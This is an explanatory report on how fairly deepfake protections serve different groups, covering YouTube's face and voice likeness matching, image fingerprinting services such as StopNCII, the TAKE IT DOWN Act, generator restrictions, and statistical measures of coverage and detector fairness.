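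In the first row, the two groups have almost equal numbers of false alerts, although the software is ten times worse at telling members of group B apart. The difference in false alerts grows as more people from group B post videos. A company that checked only the number of alerts in an early, mostly American trial could conclude that its matcher was fair, then find after a global launch that it was not.

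YouTube says its tool finds faces that appear altered or generated by AI, which suggests that it checks for signs of AI as well as matching faces. This second check may reduce false alerts, although the tool still flags some genuine footage. YouTube's help page does not explain how the check works. If it uses a general deepfake detector, it will add that kind of detector's own differences in accuracy between groups, and it may fail to report a correctly matched fake that looks real.

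For the victims of fakes, matching errors probably matter less than enrolment. In one hypothetical group, 40% of people enrol and the matcher finds 95% of their fakes. In another, 10% enrol and the matcher finds 85%. Even if every match led to removal, coverage would be 38% in the first group and 8.5% in the second. Raising the second group's match rate to 95% would increase its coverage to 9.5%, while raising its enrolment to 40% would increase it to 34%.

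A false match can harm someone who never enrolled, because their video can be flagged when they resemble someone who did. Groups with more false matches will have more innocent uploaders in other people's match lists. The enrolled person usually prevents the harm, since most people will recognise that a stranger is not themselves. The risk of a wrongly blocked video is greater when an agent or assistant handles hundreds of matches quickly.

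### Selfie checks that block enrolment

Face recognition can also fail people before any search begins. Identity services commonly compare an applicant's selfie with the photograph on their ID and run a liveness check, which tests whether the applicant is really in front of the camera, rather than a photograph, a video or someone in a mask. An honest applicant who fails either step has no template and is therefore not protected.

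Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) tested five commercial remote identity verification products on 3,991 people in *A Large-Scale Study of Performance and Equity of Commercial Remote Identity Verification Technologies Across Demographics*. Two performed equally well across all demographic groups, within the statistical margin. One of the others wrongly rejected Black people and people with darker skin more often than other applicants.

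One product that passed the fairness test wrongly rejected about 10.5% of applicants, give or take 4.5 points. If a platform used such a product and nobody retried, about one honest applicant in ten would fail to enrol, whatever their group. Retries help, but they help people with a good phone, decent light and patience more than others. The study does not show how often YouTube's or TikTok's verification rejects people, since the companies may use other products or settings.

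The attacker described by Amada and colleagues, who turns the photograph on a stolen ID into a live deepfake, could use it to pass these checks, enrol as the victim and see where the victim's face appears. In September 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security widened its tests of remote identity checks to cover deepfakes and AI-generated documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). A vendor can respond to such tests by making its checks stricter, but stricter checks will also reject more honest people unless the underlying software improves. The extra rejections would probably fall most heavily on the group the check already served worst.

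### From faces to voices

Until recently, likeness matching on YouTube covered only faces. Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* (2026) pointed out this limit when the tool opened to all adults. A forger could add a clone of a doctor's voice to a genuine video of her waiting room, and the software would have nothing to match because her face wasn't shown.

In September 2026 YouTube announced that it would add speaking voices to its likeness detection. *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout, 2026) reported in October that this was due later in the year, along with enrolment by mobile phone. According to *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026), the voice check is an additional layer meant to make matches more accurate. That is a more limited job than searching every soundtrack for a clone. On 4 December, *How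 we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026) announced a separate tool that searches YouTube for AI imitations of a participating artist's singing. The tool is for artists and their representatives, so a doctor whose speech has been cloned cannot yet get an equivalent search.

Voice is better used as a second check because software that compares voices is generally less accurate than software that compares faces. An equal error rate of 1% would be a respectable research result for speaker recognition, but at that threshold the software would wrongly accept one stranger in 100. A search of a million voices a day would then give each enrolled person 10,000 false alerts. The same software could be very helpful if used only on videos in which the face already matches. At the same error rate, the person with ten false face matches a day would be left with one every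 ten days.

Requiring a voice match as well as a face match would remove fewer false matches in practice than it would if face and voice errors were independent. A stranger who passes the face check is likely to be of the same sex and a similar age, so their voice will also be closer to the enrolled person's than a random voice would be. If both matches were required, the software would also miss fakes that pair the person's face with somebody else's voice, which is what a scammer who makes little effort produces. Ranking the list by voice score, without removing anything, would avoid this.

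Voice matching also works less well for some groups. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (Hutiri and Ding, 2022) found that systems from a research challenge built on VoxCeleb interviews performed worst for women and speakers from outside the United States. The study covered research systems that verify genuine speech, so it isn't direct evidence about YouTube's matcher or cloned voices. Still, adding voice matching could help some people less than others. An enrolled woman from Lagos might get more false alerts from the face check, and the voice check might then clear up fewer of them.

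If the software scores two different women's voices as too similar, it will fail to dismiss false face matches. It will also wrongly dismiss real matches if it scores two recordings of the same woman as too different, perhaps because one came over a bad phone line. A company would have to measure both kinds of error for each group, on cloned speech as well as genuine recordings.

### What enrolment costs in privacy

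YouTube asks people who enrol to provide a selfie video, their legal name and a government ID so that it can find copies of their face. It keeps the video, name and face template for up to three years after the person last signed in, and deletes them if the person turns the tool off. Because each sign-in restarts the three years, the data of someone who signs in every week doesn't expire while the tool is on. Information from the ID also stays in the person's Google payments profile, which they have to delete separately.

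Consent to face matching on YouTube already includes some use of voice. The terms let YouTube use sound from a person's own videos to search for their voice, and ask them for a voice sample later. Ticking a separate, optional box lets the company use face and voice templates to improve its matching models. YouTube says that it does not train its generative models on the enrolment data without consent.

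An earlier version of that assurance did not satisfy critics. In December 2025, intellectual-property experts told CNBC that the sign-up form referred to Google's general privacy policy, which allowed the company to train AI on public content, including biometric information. YouTube replied that Google had never trained AI models on creators' biometric data, and that it would consider clearer wording but keep its policy. Two of the critics, Dan Neely of Vermillio and Luke Arrigoni of Loti, run companies that sell likeness monitoring, and said they would not currently recommend YouTube's tool to their clients. Their commercial interest is a reason for caution, but the gap between the help page and the form was real, and YouTube's promise could change if company policy changed.

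Malwarebytes reports a broader worry among privacy advocates that such tools will make it normal to hand biometric data to large technology companies. People can't change their faces after a leak the way they can change a password. A leak from one of these databases would also be unusually useful to a forger, because it would include a verified selfie video with a legal name.

Face matching also affects the privacy of people who have not enrolled. To find enrolled faces, YouTube's software examines every face in a new video, including children's. YouTube says that it immediately discards the data on faces that do not match and that it cannot identify anyone who has not signed up. It relies on consent to scan enrolled people and on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that does not require consent, to scan everyone else. If the discarding works as described, the intrusion on each bystander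 is brief, but bystanders do not benefit from the scan.

During an earlier test with creators, TikTok told Net Influencer that it does not retain ID documents and uses facial information only for matching and for identifying unauthorised use. Meta said in its 2024 announcement that it would delete the face data from each advertisement immediately after the comparison, whether or not it found a match.

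Enrolling makes more sense for some people than for others. Doctor Mike's face is already in hundreds of hours of public video, so a template reveals little more about him, and each week he gets a list of fakes to act on. Someone who has never posted a video gives up more privacy and will probably never see an alert. Most private people would be rational to decline, though a few of them will later need the protection. People with particular reason to fear a leak, such as protesters or those hiding from a violent partner, may decline even when they are likely targets of fakes.

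Automatic enrolment would remove the burden of signing up, as it does for Meta's public figures. Extending it to the whole population would require a searchable template of nearly everyone who uses the platform. Facebook once had something close to that, and in 2021 Meta announced that it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people, citing public concern about the technology. A platform could instead prompt people to enrol when they become more likely targets, such as when they report a first fake or when a clinic starts to publish videos of its doctors. This would not catch the first fake, but it would offer people like Perumal protection when they had reason to accept the drawbacks of enrolling.

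## Image fingerprints and name lists: private people and public figures

Someone who doesn't want to give a platform a template of her face can give it the fingerprint of a single picture. Services for victims of intimate-image abuse, such as StopNCII.org, work this way, and their software doesn't need to recognise anyone. Some companies that run image and voice generators instead use lists of names, mostly those of famous people.

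### How a perceptual hash works

A perceptual hash is a short code that changes little when a picture changes little. A toy version shrinks the picture to a grid of four squares by four and measures the brightness of each square. It then writes 1 for every square brighter than the median and 0 for the rest. Suppose the brightness values, on a scale from 0 to 255, are these:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
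| 200 | 190 | 60 | 50 |
| 180 | 170 | 70 | 40 |
| 90 | 120 | 110 | 30 |
| 80 | 140 | 130 | 20 |

The median is 100, so the code is 1100 1100 0110 0110. Suppose someone saves the picture at half the size, brightens it and uploads it again. The size makes no difference, because the software shrinks every picture to the same grid. Brightening makes little difference, because it raises the median along with everything else. But these edits introduce small errors. If the third row becomes 118, 139, 116 and 52, and the median becomes 117, the first square in that row now counts as bright and the third as dark, so two bits of the code flip.

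| Picture | Code | Bits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1100 1100 0110 0110 | 0 |
| Resized and brightened copy | 1100 1100 1100 0110 | 2 |
| New picture of the same woman | 0110 1001 1100 0011 | 8 |

A system that tolerates two differing bits between fingerprints would recognise the copy. The new picture's fingerprint differs in half its bits, as the fingerprints of two unrelated pictures would on average.

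PDQ, one of the methods that StopNCII uses for photographs, applies the same idea in more detail. It shrinks the picture to a 64-by-64 grid, measures 256 broad patterns of light and dark, and records whether each measurement is above the median, which gives a 256-bit code. Meta, which published PDQ in 2019, recommends treating two pictures as copies if their codes differ in at most 31 bits. If the bits of unrelated pictures were independent coin flips, two codes would differ in about 128 bits, give or take 8, so accidental matches should be very rare.

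StopNCII uses MD5 for videos, which computes a code from the exact contents of a file. Saving a video again at a different quality produces an unrelated code, so a victim's videos are less well protected than her photographs.

Codes in different formats can't be compared. The Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* (child sexual abuse material) describes how two non-profits had to reprocess more than 220,000 known abuse videos before Google's and Meta's systems could use the codes.

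This arithmetic doesn't depend on who is in the picture, so there is little reason to expect the gaps between groups seen in face and voice detectors. Protection is unequal because of whose pictures get into the bank of stored codes.

### StopNCII and Take It Down

To use StopNCII, a victim needs a copy of the picture. According to the service's *FAQ*, only the person in the picture can open a case, she must have been an adult at the time, and the picture must be nude or sexual. Software on her own phone or computer computes the picture's code and sends only the code. She gets a case number and a PIN to follow or withdraw the case. According to the charity SWGfL, which runs the service, moderators at a participating platform remove a matching picture if it breaks the platform's own rules.

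Meta helped develop StopNCII and uses it on Facebook and Instagram. TikTok, Reddit, Snapchat and Bumble have also joined, and Neowin has reported partnerships with Google and Microsoft's search engine Bing. Bluesky joined in 2025. The service doesn't cover most private messages, because encryption prevents the fingerprint comparison.

By November 2025, StopNCII was protecting two million images, almost twice as many as a year earlier, and had supported more than 785,000 cases, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). These figures measure what victims submitted, not how many uploads the fingerprints blocked or how many of the images were synthetic.

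StopNCII sends anyone who was under 18 in the picture to Take It Down, a similar service run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit. Take It Down also computes the code on the user's device, and its participants include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat. Britain's counterpart is Report Remove. CARE's *Children report record numbers of online sextortion attempts* (2026) counts 1,894 reports to it by under-18s in 2025. Of these, 394 followed blackmail over images that the child had shared with a predator. The victims of this crime are overwhelmingly boys aged 14 to 17.

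None of these services would have helped Divya Perumal, because an advertisement for an eye treatment is not an intimate image.

### A new fake has no stored copy

StopNCII accepts sexual deepfakes on the same terms as real pictures, so a victim who has a copy of a fake can ask platforms to block it. But a fake can't be fingerprinted until someone makes it. A fingerprint of the ordinary photograph it starts from, perhaps a school portrait, wouldn't match the fake, and StopNCII wouldn't accept that photograph anyway.

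Running the photograph through the tool again produces a new picture with a new code. If the tool leaves most of the picture alone, the two codes might still be close enough to match, but a new pose or background would put them far apart. StopNCII accepts at most 20 images per case, so a victim would need three cases to report fifty versions, and the abuser could make another fifty before the victim finished the forms.

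She also has to know that the picture exists. Education Week (2025) reported that in a survey of 1,200 young Americans by the child-safety group Thorn, 27% of those who had made deepfake nudes said they had kept them to themselves. Few respondents admitted making any, so the percentage is rough, but the victims of those pictures would have had no reason to look for them.

The losses multiply. Suppose half of victims find out in time to act, 80% of those can get a copy, half of the reposts go to participating platforms, and 80% of these are close enough to match. Then

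0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16%

of the reposts would be caught, even if every victim had heard of the service and used it.

### What classifiers can find

In 2025, *Image Intercept*, a matching tool from the British charity Internet Watch Foundation, compared 12.6 million files with the charity's list of known child abuse imagery and confirmed 16,339 matches. It would not have detected a new abuse image, because the image would not have been on the list.

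A classifier can flag an image that nobody has seen before. Like a general detector, it is a network trained on labelled examples, but it estimates whether a picture is sexual or shows a child. The main difficulty is scale. Thorn's *2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that companies used its tools on about 1.1 trillion files between January and June and found 1.4 million suspected abuse files, or about one in 780,000. A classifier with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would have flagged over a billion harmless files in the same set. Operators have to either set very strict thresholds, and so miss more new images, or run the classifier on a smaller set of suspicious files.

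For adults there is a second difficulty, since a classifier can recognise nudity but not a lack of consent. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* points out that a request from the person shown may be the only way for a platform to know that a picture isn't lawful adult pornography. This doubt doesn't arise with sexual images of children, so classifiers can do more for a 14-year-old than for a 24-year-old. Even then, US law requires platforms to report apparent child abuse material once they know of it, but not to search for it, as Shehan (2026) explained in testimony to the Senate for NCMEC.

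### The 48-hour duty

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which is separate from NCMEC's service of the same name, became US law in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish real or synthetic intimate images of someone without their consent. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with known identical copies. According to the National Law Review, a request needs a signature, enough information to locate the image, a statement that the person did not consent, and contact details. The victim doesn't have to hold a copy or be an adult, so the law covers some people whom StopNCII cannot.

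The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the duty. On the first day, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests. It had written to 15 large companies the week before. Later that month it warned 12 "nudify" websites, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, that they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). The FTC stated in the letters that it had not formally determined that anyone had broken the law. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), by NCOSE, a campaign group that supported the law, reports the first seizures of web domains under it.

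How often platforms meet the deadline is unknown, because the Act does not require them to publish how many requests they receive or how long they take to handle them. Techdirt has asked them to publish these figures voluntarily. There is better evidence about how hard it is to make a request. For *Mapping the Burden* (2026), Harlan, Jo and Crockett went through the reporting steps on seven services, including Facebook, TikTok, X and Google Search, as a victim would. They found that most platforms leave a reported image visible while they review it, and that some hide it only from the person who reported it. Platforms also differ in how they categorize synthetic images. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* found that Instagram's app sent Americans who wanted to file a detailed report to a separate form outside the app.

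The Act also creates a risk of false accusation. A platform can be fined for leaving up an unlawful picture but is immune from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. The law does not penalise dishonest requests or guarantee an appeal. Techdirt predicts that queer and trans people and sex workers will lose the most lawful material this way, but nobody can check this without published figures.

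### Lists of names and rules for everyone

Removal comes after the harm, so some companies try to stop their generators from making the fake. The simplest method is to refuse requests that name certain people. DALL·E 3, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2023, declined requests for public figures by name. In March 2025 OpenAI dropped that general refusal for adults in its GPT-4o image generator and let public figures opt out instead. An opt-out requires public figures to know about the list and ask to be added.

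The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs introduced a list of "no-go voices" in early 2024, soon after a fake phone message imitating President Biden. Its software compares the recording a customer wants to clone with the voices on the list and blocks matches. The list initially covered candidates for president or prime minister in the United States and Britain, but not mayors or head teachers.

Extending such lists to everyone would create a register of the population's names, faces and voices, with the same privacy problems that likeness matching already has on a smaller scale. Adding private people's names would also do little to protect them. A generator has learned what presidents look like from thousands of pictures, so a president's name in a prompt is enough to produce his face. If someone types "Divya Perumal", the software will probably invent a woman. To copy the real woman's face,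 a forger has to upload her photograph, and the prompt then doesn't need her name.

Rules that cover uploaded photographs of any real person avoid this problem. When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 in September 2025, it refused uploads that showed a realistic person. In January 2026, X announced that its chatbot, Grok, would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. To apply such a rule, the software must recognise that a photograph shows a real person and what the user wants done to it, but it doesn't need to identify the person. A schoolgirl gets the same protection as a minister, without having to sign up for anything. The detector could still work less well for some groups, and companies would have to measure that.

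X adopted its rule late. Harlan and colleagues cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok made three million sexualised images within days of X adding its editing feature to the main site. The Center extrapolated this from a sample of 20,000 images and counted people in swimwear as well as nudes, so the figure does not mean three million fake nudes of real people.

The equivalent rule for voices is that the speaker must consent, for instance by reading out a new sentence before the software will clone their voice. Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products in March 2025 and found that four had no technical way to check for consent. Anyone with a recording could clone a voice on those four, and in most cases only had to tick a box.

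Some governments have begun to set rules for everyone by law. The European Union's ban on nudify apps has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, published that month. Minnesota has passed a ban on nudification technology, and xAI, the company behind Grok, sued in July 2026 to block it. Mike Masnick of Techdirt thinks people should shun such apps, but he argues that the Minnesota law is written so broadly that it is probably unconstitutional.

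Lists and rules don't work when a forger runs the model on his own computer, because no company is there to refuse the request. Harlan and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of particular people, 96% of which targeted women.

### Who appears in sexual deepfakes

In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) used Google to search 160 websites known for sexual deepfakes, "celebrity leaks" or covert photographs for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU. The searches, run in July, linked 138 women and nine men to such material, or about one woman in 14 and one man in 500. After adjustment for age, prominence, politics and other factors, the odds of being linked to it were 33 times higher for women. Among women, ministers and party leaders had higher odds than other members.

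To check the method, Shultz also searched for 100 invented names. None produced a deepfake, but seven matched the names of real adult performers. Seven in 100 is about the same as one in 14, so the result for women depends on how carefully the study excluded such coincidences. The much lower rate for men and the higher rate for senior women suggest that coincidence is not the main explanation, although adult performers with matching names may more often be women.

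"Linked to" also covers much more than fake pictures. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, repeated the search in September for all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites. They found 46 women and four men, and describe the women as about one in six women members. Only eight people, all women, appeared in live fake images, or roughly 3% of the women in the Parliament. Another 22 members appeared on what the researchers call gateway pages, which put a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudify tool. A fingerprint cannot match anything on such a page, because the fake does not exist until a visitor makes it. Many of the remaining hits were search results for pages that no longer existed.

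Name searches miss people whom the forger doesn't name, which probably includes most private victims. Surveys of young people reach some of them. In February 2026, UNICEF estimated that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year, according to CADE's *UNICEF calls for criminalisation of AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026). UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* says the estimate comes from nationally representative household surveys of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 per country. In the worst-affected countries, the share was about one in 25, or some 40 children in a sample that size. The estimate leaves out children who did not know about a fake or did not want to tell an interviewer.

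Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them* reports a nationally representative 2026 survey of 1,314 people aged 13 to 17 in the United States. Eight per cent said they had made AI sexual content, including 11% of boys and 4% of girls. These figures cover AI sexual content in general, so some of it may not show a real classmate.

In the summer of 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) surveyed 1,316 high school students online, and 15% had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, according to its *Survey Research on Student, Teacher, and Parent Experiences* (2024). In Marketplace's *Illicit sexually explicit deepfakes are becoming a problem in schools* (2024), CDT's Elizabeth Laird translated this into 2.3 million affected students. The 2.3 million are students who had heard of a case, and a whole school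 can hear about one fake. Accounts of deepfakes in schools often cite the 15% figure, but CDT has a more recent figure of 12%, according to Common Sense Media (2026).

In the 2024 survey, 43% of teachers who knew of a deepfake at their school said it showed a member of staff, and 58% said it showed a student, according to 404 Media's *Schools are failing to protect students from non-consensual deepfakes, report shows*. Common Sense Media describes a Louisiana case in which a middle school expelled a girl for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making fake nudes of her and her friends.

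The strongest evidence concerns sex, with women the main targets in the data on politicians, downloadable models and the tools themselves. Shultz cites an estimate by the research group AI Forensics that 95% of attempts to sexualise pictures with popular tools on the website Hugging Face targeted women. Being prominent increases the risk for women politicians, but most of the schoolgirls in these surveys have no public profile that could put them on a name list.

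### Cloned voices and fraud

Voice-clone fraud harms both the person whose voice the scammer copies and the person who answers the phone. The evidence on both is poor. In 2023 the security company McAfee surveyed about 7,000 adults in seven countries, and one in ten said an AI voice scam had targeted them. Starling Bank surveyed about 3,000 British adults in 2024, and 28% said one had targeted them in the past year alone.

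Differences between countries and years could explain part of that gap, but both surveys also depended on people knowing whether a voice was synthetic. People fooled by a good clone may still believe the call was real, and people who heard an ordinary impostor on a bad line may blame AI. Both companies also had a commercial interest in the subject. So the surveys can't show which groups scammers target most.

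A list of famous voices is little use against scammers who impersonate private people. A scammer who wants money from a grandmother copies her grandson's voice, and a few seconds of it from a holiday video may be enough. No company has his voice on its list, so her protection depends on whether the cloning service asks for his consent and whether she hangs up and calls him back.

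## What a fair coverage standard would have to specify

A fair standard would have to measure coverage as well as test detectors. Testing detectors alone would miss the grandson whose voice is on no company's list and the surgeon whose fake ran as an unsearchable advertisement, because both lack protection even when no detector makes a mistake.

### Coverage as a product

For a service that people sign up to, such as likeness matching, coverage is four shares multiplied together:

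coverage = eligible × enrolled × found × acted on

Here "eligible" is the share of the group that may use the service, and "enrolled" is the share of eligible people who have joined. "Found" is the share of their fakes that the software detects, and "acted on" is the share of those finds that lead to removal or some other remedy. In a hypothetical group, 90% are eligible, 2% of those enrol, the software finds 90% of their fakes, and the platform acts on 70% of the finds:

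0.9 × 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 1.1%

| Change | Coverage |
|---|---|
| None | 1.13% |
| Software finds 95% of fakes | 1.20% |
| Software finds every fake | 1.26% |
| Platform acts on every find | 1.62% |
| Enrolment doubles to 4% | 2.27% |

Raising a share from *p* to 100% multiplies coverage by 1/*p*. Perfect software could therefore multiply this group's coverage by only 1.11, while full enrolment would multiply it by 50.

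The multiplication works only if testers measure each share among the people who passed the previous step. Early members such as Doctor Mike have years of public footage, so a found rate measured on them would probably overstate how well the software serves someone who joins with one selfie.

Small differences between groups also compound:

| | Group A | Group B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 90% | 70% | 1.3 |
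| Enrolled | 4% | 1% | 4.0 |
| Found | 95% | 85% | 1.1 |
| Acted on | 80% | 60% | 1.3 |
| Coverage | 2.7% | 0.36% | 7.7 |

Members of group A are nearly eight times as likely to be protected, but a regulator who examined only the matching software would find a ten-percentage-point gap and might consider it tolerable.

A general detector needs no enrolment, so its first two shares are both 100%. If it finds half of all fakes and the platform acts on a fifth of those, coverage is 10%, about nine times the coverage of the far more accurate matcher in the first example. Acting on only a fifth is realistic when most flags are wrong and reviewers can't get through them all.

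The standard also has to set a deadline for "acted on". If a scam advertisement's views per hour halve every 12 hours, a platform that removes it after 48 hours is too late to prevent 94% of the views. Coverage counts only people whose likeness someone has copied, so patients deceived by an invented surgeon need a separate measure, such as the share of reported health scams that a platform removes within a day.

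### Four aims that compete

Even with good figures for every group, people can disagree about which results are fair.

A standard could aim for equal error rates, so that nobody's chance of a missed fake or a false accusation depends on their group. The great advantage is that people don't first have to agree on how much error is acceptable. A company can't excuse a gap between groups by pointing to a good average, and a customer can understand a complaint about the gap without knowing anything about detectors. The trouble is that a detector can equalize error rates by doing worse for some groups without doing better for any, which is how entrants who flagged every image could top a fairness contest.

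A standard could also aim for the same minimum for every group, for instance by requiring a detector to catch at least 85% of fakes and flag at most 2% of genuine items. This suits missed fakes, because most of the harm they do doesn't depend on how other groups fare. But someone has to choose the numbers. On the unfamiliar forgery method that Brown and Russell tested, Xception was right only 31% of the time for its worst-served group. A demanding minimum would have excluded Xception, while one low enough for it to pass would have protected almost nobody.

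Brown and Russell's threshold methods pursue a third aim, the highest possible accuracy for the worst-served group. The philosopher John Rawls defended a similar principle for the basic institutions of society, arguing that people who didn't know what position they would occupy would want the lowest position to be as good as possible. Applied strictly to a detector, the principle can greatly increase the total number of missed fakes. Suppose the majority has 9,000 fakes and a minority 1,000, and the detector catches 95% and 80% of them. A change that moved those rates to 85% and 81% would raise the minimum, but it would catch only ten more of the minority's fakes while missing 900 more of the majority's. The worst-served group in a test is also often the smallest, so a developer may end up tuning the detector to random variation in a small sample.

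The fourth aim is more protection for people at greater risk. If forgers target ten in every 1,000 members of one group and one in every 1,000 of another, 50% coverage of both leaves 5 unprotected victims per 1,000 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. The first group would need 95% coverage to match the second group's rate. Women in politics have a strong claim to extra protection because sexual deepfake sites are linked to their names much more often than to men's.

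Risk is hard to measure fairly, though, because records include only the fakes that somebody found. Suppose forgers copy ten in every 1,000 people in each of two groups, and existing safeguards find 90% of the fakes in the first group and 30% in the second. The records would then include nine victims per 1,000 people in the first group and three in the second. An operator who allocated protection according to those records would give three times as much to the first group, which was already better protected.

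The best basis for a standard is probably a minimum level of performance for every group, with separate limits on missed fakes and false alarms. People at high risk should also get extra help with enrolment, since this harms no one else. Unequal rates are still a useful warning, so an operator whose false alarm rates differ widely between groups should have to explain why, even if every group is within the limit.

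### Equal error rates and equally reliable flags

A detector can treat groups equally in two reasonable senses. It can have the same error rates for every group, or the same share of each group's flagged items can really be fake. If fakes make up a larger share of one group's items than another's, a detector that catches some fakes and also flags some genuine items cannot meet both standards.

Take 10,000 videos from each of two groups, and a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% for both:

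| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes among 10,000 videos | 100 | 500 |
| Fakes flagged | 90 | 450 |
| Genuine videos flagged | 99 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47.6% | 82.6% |

The error rates are identical, but more than half of the flags in group A are wrong, against about one in six in group B. The reason is visible when the share of correct flags is written as odds, with π again as the share of items that are fake:

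odds that a flag is correct = [π ÷ (1 − π)] × (TPR ÷ FPR)

With equal error rates, the ratio of detection rate to false alarm rate is the same for both groups. The underlying odds of harm are 1/99 for group A and 1/19 for group B, so the odds that a flag is correct must differ by a factor of 5.2. To make A's flags as reliable as B's at the same detection rate, the operator would have to cut A's false alarm rate to about 0.19%, which would make the error rates unequal. The only exception is a detector with no false alarms, because all its flags are correct. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, published versions of this result around 2016, during a dispute over software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

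Moderators who learn that flags in group B are usually right may check them less carefully, which would leave the 95 genuine uploaders there worse off than the 99 in group A. If moderators learn to distrust flags in group A, they may dismiss more of the fakes there.

Calibration is meant to make a score mean the same thing for everyone. In a calibrated detector, for example, 80% of the items scored at 0.8 are fake. Brown and Russell's face-embedding correction reduced Xception's calibration error on OpenForensics by 73% overall, 65% for women and 76% for men. But calibration depends on how common fakes are in the calibration data. If a detector is calibrated on equal numbers of fake and genuine items, a score of 0.8 means the odds that an item is fake are 4 to 1. On a platform where 1% of uploads are fake, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 99, or a chance of about 4%.

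A standard has to choose whether to prioritise equal limits on error rates or the share of flags that are correct. Equal limits make more sense where a flag triggers an automatic penalty, because people with genuine videos care about their chance of being penalised. The share of correct flags matters more where a detector's result goes to a reporter or a court, and the operator should publish that share with the assumed prevalence of fakes.

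### How many recordings a test needs

A detector that makes no errors in a small test may still have a high error rate. If the true false alarm rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent genuine items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence statement:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

To show that a false alarm rate is under 1%, a tester needs to check 300 genuine items from each group and find no false alarms. If one turns up, the tester needs about 475 items from that group.

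Good detectors would often fail such a test by chance. A detector with a true false alarm rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 items without an error. At 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, the chance of passing is 74% for one group but only 1.5% for all 14 groups that Brown and Russell used. A larger test is fairer to developers. With 1,000 items per group, a detector can make up to four errors and still show a rate under 1%. The detector with the 0.1% rate would then pass in all 14 groups about 95% of the time.

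Measuring a rate takes more data than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a rate of about 5% to within one point either way, with 95% confidence, a tester needs

*n* = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,800

genuine items per group. The difference between two groups measured this way still has a margin of about 1.4 points. For a good chance (80%) of detecting a gap between 5% and 7%, the test needs about 2,200 items in each group.

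All of these figures assume that the items are independent, but ten clips of one person usually aren't. If each person supplies *m* clips, and ρ is the correlation between the detector's errors on two clips of the same person, then

effective number of items = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If 1,800 clips come from 180 people, and clips from the same person have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 330. Many datasets in this field have far fewer people in each group, sometimes only about ten.

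The number of groups also has to stay manageable. Two genders, seven ancestries and 20 languages make 280 combinations, and 1,800 recordings for each would mean 504,000 in total. Testing by language alone needs 36,000, which also provide 18,000 for each gender if they are split evenly. But testing one characteristic at a time can miss problems that affect a combination, such as the high false alarm rate for Asian women in Trinh and Liu's audit. A reasonable compromise is to require 1,800 recordings for each gender, ancestry and language, and perhaps 300 for each combination that earlier audits give reason to suspect.

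The same arithmetic applies to fakes, which are harder to collect.

### What the ISO standard and GARBE measure

ISO/IEC 19795-10, an international standard published in 2024, comes closest to what is needed. It covers how testers should estimate and report differences in how well biometric systems enrol and recognise people from different demographic groups. It applies to the selfie checks and face matching that determine who gets into a likeness service and whose copies it finds. It has no pass mark, is binding only if a law or contract refers to it, and does not cover software that detects synthetic recordings.

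Testers often want one number that summarises all the groups. John Howard and colleagues proposed one in 2022, the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability, or GARBE. It borrows the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, and applies it separately to two kinds of error:

GARBE = α × Gini(false match rates) + (1 − α) × Gini(missed match rates)

Zero means that the groups have equal rates, and higher scores mean more inequality. The weight α reflects how much the user cares about each error. With two groups whose rates are *a* and *b*, and the usual correction for small numbers of groups, the Gini coefficient is simply

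|*a* − *b*| ÷ (*a* + *b*)

The coefficient has some odd properties that would matter in a standard for deepfake detection. The table shows the coefficient for missed fakes and false alarms, with α set to one half, starting from the groups in the first section's example.

| Detector | Missed fakes, A and B | False alarms, A and B | GARBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% and 20% | 5% and 10% | 0.47 |
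| Half of decisions by coin flip | 27.5% and 35% | 27.5% and 30% | 0.08 |
| Much better detector | 1% and 5% | 0.5% and 1.5% | 0.58 |

The detector that flips coins gets by far the best score, and the much better detector gets the worst, even though it makes fewer errors of each kind in both groups. This happens because the coefficient compares rates with one another and ignores how high they are.

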